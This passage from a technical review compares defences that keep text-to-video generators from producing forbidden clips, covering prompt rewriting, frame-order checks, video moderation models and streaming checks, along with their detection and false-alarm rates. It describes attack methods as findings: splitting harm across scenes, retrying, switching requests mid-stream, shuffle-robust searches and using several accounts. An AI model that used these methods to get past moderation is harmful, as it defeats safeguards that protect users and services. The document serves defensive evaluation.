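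| Show the frames in order | Order-blindness | A large model processes every clip | Only on a small set of clips, without a false-alarm rate |
| Describe the clip and moderate the description | Order-blindness, if the description keeps the order of events | Several models process every clip | No |
| Check during generation | Sparse sampling | The check needs the generator's internal state | Only on requests that resemble it |

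### Inferring the missing events

Zou and colleagues' system, TrajShield, uses a language model to analyze prompts such as the earlier one with the vase, the cat and the broom. The model first separates what stays the same (the room, the table, the visual style) from what changes. It then writes the changes as a beginning, a middle and an end, and fills in the most likely missing event, in which the cat knocks the vase off the table.

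Each of the three states then gets three risk scores between 0 and 1. They measure whether the state is harmful in itself, whether the change from the previous state leads towards harm, and whether the story would end in harm if it continued. The highest score counts:

$$r_k = \max\left(r_k^{\text{content}},\ r_k^{\text{change}},\ r_k^{\text{outlook}}\right).$$

If no state exceeds a threshold, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged. Otherwise the system keeps everything before the first state that exceeds it and rewrites the rest, so the user gets a video instead of a refusal. For example, the cat might now land beside the vase, and the woman might sweep up some spilt soil.

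Zou and colleagues tested this defence on 700 forbidden requests from the benchmark by Miao and colleagues. It reduced the share of requests that led to a harmful video from between 51% and 91%, depending on the service, to between 16% and 21%. For sequential actions, the average over the six services fell from 60% to 14%. A language model with a general instruction to make prompts safe did much worse, with rates of 31% to 52% on the three services where the researchers compared the two.

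The system also reduced the success rate of scene splitting, which had reached 93.3% on Sora 2. With the defence in place, every attack Zou and colleagues tried succeeded about 6% to 21% of the time on every service.

In their tests on Kling, a partial defence did worse than none, which is hard to explain. Requests for sequential actions succeeded 28% of the time with no defence, but 64% of the time when the researchers kept the defence and removed only its final rewriting stage. For coherent context, the rate rose from 42% to 72%. Perhaps the defence's analysis turned vague prompts into a clear beginning, middle and end, which helped the generator depict the event, much as scene splitting does.

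Success rates also depend on the language model, ranging from 16% to 42% for gore on Kling across five models. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that three states may be too few for a long clip.

Zou and colleagues tested harmless use on 300 descriptions of everyday activities, and the videos matched the prompts about as well as before. But they don't report how often the system rewrote a harmless prompt, and everyday activities are an easier test than a film director's scenes. They give the example of replacing a physical fight with an intense verbal standoff. That change protects a service that forbids fights, but it spoils the scene for a director whose fight was within the rules.

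### Showing the frames in order

A vision-language model that receives the frames in order can tell the growing crack from a repair, provided that it actually uses the order.

Cao and colleagues tested this by having their judge model score harmful clips and shuffled copies. They report the AUC, which here is the chance that an ordered clip scores higher than a shuffled one. Guessing and single-frame checks both give 0.50. The judge model reached 0.74, and human ratings reached 0.84.

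Cao and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The same judge had already selected the clips as harmful, which makes the test partly circular. They didn't measure how often the judge would flag harmless videos, and they don't report a separate detection result for scene-split prompts.

Other researchers have trained models specifically to moderate video. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) presented an early one with 8 billion parameters. A small network divides the video into events, and the system takes one frame from each. The model takes these frames and the written rules as input and produces a description, a verdict for each rule and an explanation. It took 3.9 seconds per video. Its accuracy, averaged over six kinds of harm, was 72.6% on real videos and 72.0% on generated ones, compared with 43.4% and 44.8% for GPT-4o.

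Taking one frame per event saves a lot of computing, but it can remove the frames needed to see a crack grow. If the network treats the whole shot as one event, the model receives a single picture of a cracked vase. The model would do better with a clip that cuts from a whole vase to a broken one, because each shot would probably supply a frame.

Later models include OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni, which also handle text, still images and sound. In *SafeLens*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) found wrong labels in SafeWatch's training data and trained their own model on a selected 2.4% of it. In their system, a small classifier first gives a verdict based on the internal representation of a vision-language model. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.9, the system captions each sampled frame, and the vision-language model reasons through the captions and frames before deciding. The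 classifier takes about 0.04 seconds and the second stage about 5 seconds, for an average of 1.76 seconds per video.

Nahin and colleagues compared several models on generated videos. The middle column below averages their results for the six kinds of harm.

| Model | Harmful videos in the right category | Harmless videos passed |
|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch | 54% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 91% |
| OmniGuard-3B, trained further on SafeWatch's data | 73% | 35% |
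| SafeLens, quick stage only | 71% | 88% |
| SafeLens, both stages | 76% | 80% |

The version of OmniGuard in this table flagged almost two thirds of the harmless videos, but the paper reports a higher overall accuracy for it than for SafeWatch (67.7% against 59.5%). Overall accuracy gives equal weight to seven categories, and harmless videos are only one of them. The ranking would be very different on a real service, where most videos are harmless.

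The middle column probably understates how many harmful videos each model would stop, because a violent video labeled as abuse counts as an error even though the service would still block it. SafeWatch's 54% is well below the 72% its developers reported for generated videos, which may reflect differences in the test videos or the scoring. Neither team tested its model against a temporal decomposition attack, and their categories describe the kind of content, not whether the harm depends on order.

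### Describing the clip in words

A text description of the video helps only if it records that the crack grows. A text classifier would pass "A blue vase stands on a shelf", and the model writing the description is unlikely to mention a hairline crack unless it is given the rule.

*T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) combines descriptions of the video with prompt rewriting and frame checks. Before generation, a model works out the prompt's intent, lists its risky elements, rewrites them and checks the result. It can consult similar safe and unsafe examples from a collection of 860. After generation, the system examines the clip at three scales: stretches of about 5 frames, stretches of about 15, and the whole video. An image classifier checks sampled frames from each stretch, while another model describes the stretch and a text classifier judges the description.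 If any stretch fails, the service withholds the clip.

The short stretches make it harder for a brief event to fall between two sampled frames. The description of the whole video could reveal how the vase changed.

On 280 requests from the same benchmark, the full system reduced the success rate on the open generator Open-Sora from 52.9% to 17.2%, and on Kling from 75.5% to 9.1%. In a second experiment on Open-Sora, the same full system left 22.4%, a difference that Liang and colleagues don't explain. That experiment shows what each part contributes:

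| Version | Success rate on Open-Sora |
|---|---|
| Simple rewriting | 51.1% |
| Simple rewriting and output check | 42.2% |
| Step-by-step rewriting with examples | 29.7% |
| Step-by-step rewriting with examples, and output check | 22.4% |

The output check lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 points, and better rewriting lowered it by about 20. When Liang and colleagues used a single description of the whole clip as the only defence, the rate fell from 55.6% to 53.9% on the generator CogVideoX and from 75.5% to 74.1% on Kling, and neither change is distinguishable from chance. Descriptions may work better with newer models, since asking Gemini to describe a picture story before judging it helped considerably, but T2VShield offers little evidence for this part of its design.

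They also tried GPT-4o as the only output check, giving it one frame per second. That lowered the attack success rate on CogVideoX to 47.2%, which is surprisingly high because GPT-4o also judged whether each attack had succeeded. If a service blocks every clip that GPT-4o flags, GPT-4o should find almost nothing harmful among the rest. Either GPT-4o received different instructions for the two tasks, or its verdicts varied a lot between runs.

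Liang and colleagues define a successful attack as one that produces at least one forbidden frame, so their definition excludes the growing crack. They didn't test scene splitting. The system took about 17 seconds per request on a high-end processor.

They also do not report how many harmless clips the system withheld. This omission is important because the system withholds a whole clip if it flags any one stretch. A clip of 97 frames contains at least 19 stretches of 5 frames. If the check wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless stretches and its errors were independent, it would withhold about 9% of harmless clips, and checking the longer stretches would add more chances for error.

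### Checking the video while it is being made

Some newer generators produce a video in short pieces, called chunks, and show each one to the viewer while making the next. A check on the finished clip is then too late to stop the viewer from seeing prohibited content. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, November 2026) compared ten defences for such services. Its first author, Yuxin Cao, is also the first author of *The Temporal Moderation Gap*.

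Their own method has two steps. Before the generator turns a chunk into visible frames, a small network takes 1.8 milliseconds to examine the generator's internal state and assign a suspicion score. If the score is high, the service holds back the chunk while a vision-language model examines its frames, which takes about a third of a second. If that model finds harm, the service stops the stream before the viewer sees the chunk. In the vase example, the viewer might see the vase wobble but not fall.

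The researchers measure exposure, the number of harmful frames that a viewer sees before the stream stops. The comparison covers 374 unsafe and 225 harmless streams, each 81 frames (about 5 seconds) long. Every unsafe request has two versions, one that goes straight to the harmful event and one that opens with an ordinary scene. The comparison includes 74 of the full collection's 197 streams of harmful sequential action.

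| Defence | Exposure, all unsafe streams | Exposure, sequential action from the start | Exposure, sequential action after an ordinary scene | Harmless streams interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 15.7 | 12.3 | 0% |
| Image check on every frame | 9.4 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 1.3% |
| Vision-language model on every chunk | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| Suspicion score, then vision-language model | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.4% |

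For sequential actions, the image check left about half of the exposure even though it examined every frame, so sparse sampling can't be the cause. Timing was part of the problem, because this check examined each chunk only after the chunk was released. The vision-language model removed nearly all of the exposure when it examined every chunk.

With the two-step method, the vision-language model examined only about 5 frames per harmless stream instead of 80. When the researchers applied a similar amount of checking to randomly chosen chunks, exposure was 37.2 frames, so the suspicion score was clearly useful for choosing the right chunks.

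With the image check, an ordinary opening scene greatly increased exposure in one category, pornography, from 4.8 frames to 28.0. When the vision-language model checked every chunk, exposure was zero with or without the opening scene.

These requests mostly state openly what they want. A prompt check with a vision-language model blocked 366 of the 374 unsafe requests and none of the harmless ones, so the main comparison doesn't test defences against temporal decomposition. Cao, Ding and colleagues therefore made harder requests by rewriting the 366 blocked ones up to eight times each, and 154 then passed the prompt check. Exposure for these was 14.9 frames without a defence, 2.6 with the two-step method and 1.7 with the vision-language model checking every chunk.

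The closest match to temporal decomposition is a set of 132 requests whose clauses are harmless individually but unsafe together. The prompt check blocked only 8.3% of them, and 16.7% of the resulting streams showed harm. On this set, the two-step method reduced average exposure from 5.9 frames to 4.1, a much smaller reduction than in the main comparison.

In the wider set of 509 requests that never name the harm, the sequence check left 3.3 harmful frames, while an image check at two frames per second left 2.1. Most of the harm in these streams was visible in a single frame. A service therefore can't expect to be safer overall if it replaces its frame check with a sequence check.

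The method is also limited for slow events, because the vision-language model examines one chunk at a time and each chunk lasts about three quarters of a second. A crack that takes five seconds to spread would look almost still in each chunk. The labels have the same limit, since the automatic judges and the 50 human reviewers also assessed chunks separately. Low exposure in this study therefore doesn't show that the method can stop harm that is apparent only when distant parts of a video are viewed together. Showing the model several earlier chunks along with the new one could help, but it would require more computing.

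### One million clips

Most clips on an ordinary service are harmless, so false alarms are a bigger problem than the detection rates suggest. Suppose users make one million clips, 0.1% of them harmful, and a check detects 90% of the harmful clips and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

There are 1,000 harmful clips, and the check flags 900 of them. It also flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless clips, which is 19,980. The share of flagged clips that are harmful is

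$$\frac{900}{900 + 19{,}980} \approx 4.3\%.$$

About 22 harmless clips are flagged for every harmful one. The result depends strongly on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless clips flagged | Share of flagged clips that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 2% | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| 9% | 89,910 | 1.0% |
| 20% | 199,800 | 0.4% |

The last two rates are close to those of SafeWatch and SafeLens in the tests by Nahin and colleagues. Their test videos may be harder to classify than ordinary traffic, and a larger share of a service's clips may be harmful than in this example. If 1% were harmful and the false-alarm rate were 2%, 31% of flagged clips would be harmful.

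Even the lowest false-alarm rates in the studies are uncertain. The 0.4% for the two-step method comes from one interrupted stream out of 225, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08% to 2.5%. To show with reasonable confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 harmless clips and get no false alarms.

False alarms also affect some users more than others, because drama, news and safety training films often imply harmful events. A training film for museum staff might show a vase near the edge of a table, a trolley bumping into the table and a guard catching the vase. A check that infers from the first two events that the vase breaks would block the film, even though its purpose is to teach staff how to prevent breakages.

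Cao, Ding and colleagues provide some evidence of this. Their prompt check blocked none of 225 everyday requests but 20.8% of 130 legitimate requests about amateur boxing, a slaughterhouse report and a life drawing class. If 5% of the harmless requests in the example came from such fields, the check would block about 10,400 of them, roughly ten times the number of harmful clips. Someone who makes boxing videos would have one request in five blocked, even though the check's average false-alarm rate would be only about 1%.

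### Review in stages

A flag can send the clip to a slower, more accurate check instead of leading straight to a refusal. Suppose a second model examines only the 20,880 flagged clips, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves 810 harmful and 999 harmless clips, so 45% of the remaining flags are correct.

At 5 seconds per clip, as in the slow stage of SafeLens, one processor would need 58 days to examine a million clips but 29 hours to examine only the flagged ones. However, overall detection falls from 90% to 81% because the second model rejects some correct flags.

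The 5% figure is probably too low. The second check is likely to have trouble with the harmless clips that the first wrongly flagged, particularly if both models were trained on similar data. If the second model wrongly confirmed 30% of these clips, only 12% of the remaining flags would be correct.

A second stage can increase false alarms. In SafeLens, the slow stage reviews clips the quick classifier is unsure about and can overturn either a pass or a flag. It improved harm detection but reduced the share of harmless videos passed from 88% to 80%. A service can reliably reduce false alarms only if the second stage can dismiss flags but not add them.

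Checking in stages doesn't help if the first check can't detect the harm. When an image classifier passes every frame of the growing crack, the vision-language model never receives the clip. The first stage needs some information about the sequence, which the prompt may provide. A service could infer that the prompt with the cat and the broom implies an accident, generate the clip anyway, and send it to a model that examines the frames in order. If the vase stays intact, the user gets the video. This arrangement would also suit the museum's training film, but none of these teams tested it.

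### When attackers adapt

Most of these results come from attacks that weren't designed to defeat the defence. The studies of TrajShield, T2VShield, SafeWatch and SafeLens report no tests against an attacker who knew how the system worked and tried to get around it. Zou and colleagues don't say whether prompts could be revised during the scene-splitting attack with their defence in place. If the remaining success rates of 6% to 21% applied to each attempt, 15 independent attempts would have a 60% to 97% chance of at least one success.

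Cao and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on their order-sensitive check. A search that favoured clips whose harm survived shuffling reduced the check's AUC from 0.74 to 0.52, close to guessing. But harm that survives shuffling tends to be visible in individual frames. In the vase example, the attacker would have to show loose pieces, which an image classifier can recognise. The two checks therefore work better together than either does alone, but the attack still succeeded about 30% of the time with both in place.

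Attackers can also try again. Cao, Ding and colleagues allowed four attempts per request. With the two-step method, 34% of the unsafe requests produced a stream that ran to the end, and total exposure rose from 2.5 to 8.3 frames. When the vision-language model checked every chunk, total exposure rose from 0.9 to 2.3 frames.

When the request changed halfway through a stream, the suspicion score reacted too late because the generator's internal state still reflected the harmless opening. Exposure was 10.9 frames without a defence. The two-step method reduced it only to 6.6, while running the vision-language model on every chunk reduced it to 1.5. A service could run the vision-language model on every chunk after a user changes the request or has had a stream stopped. That would limit the extra computation to a small share of streams, although an attacker with several accounts could avoid the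 rule about stopped streams.
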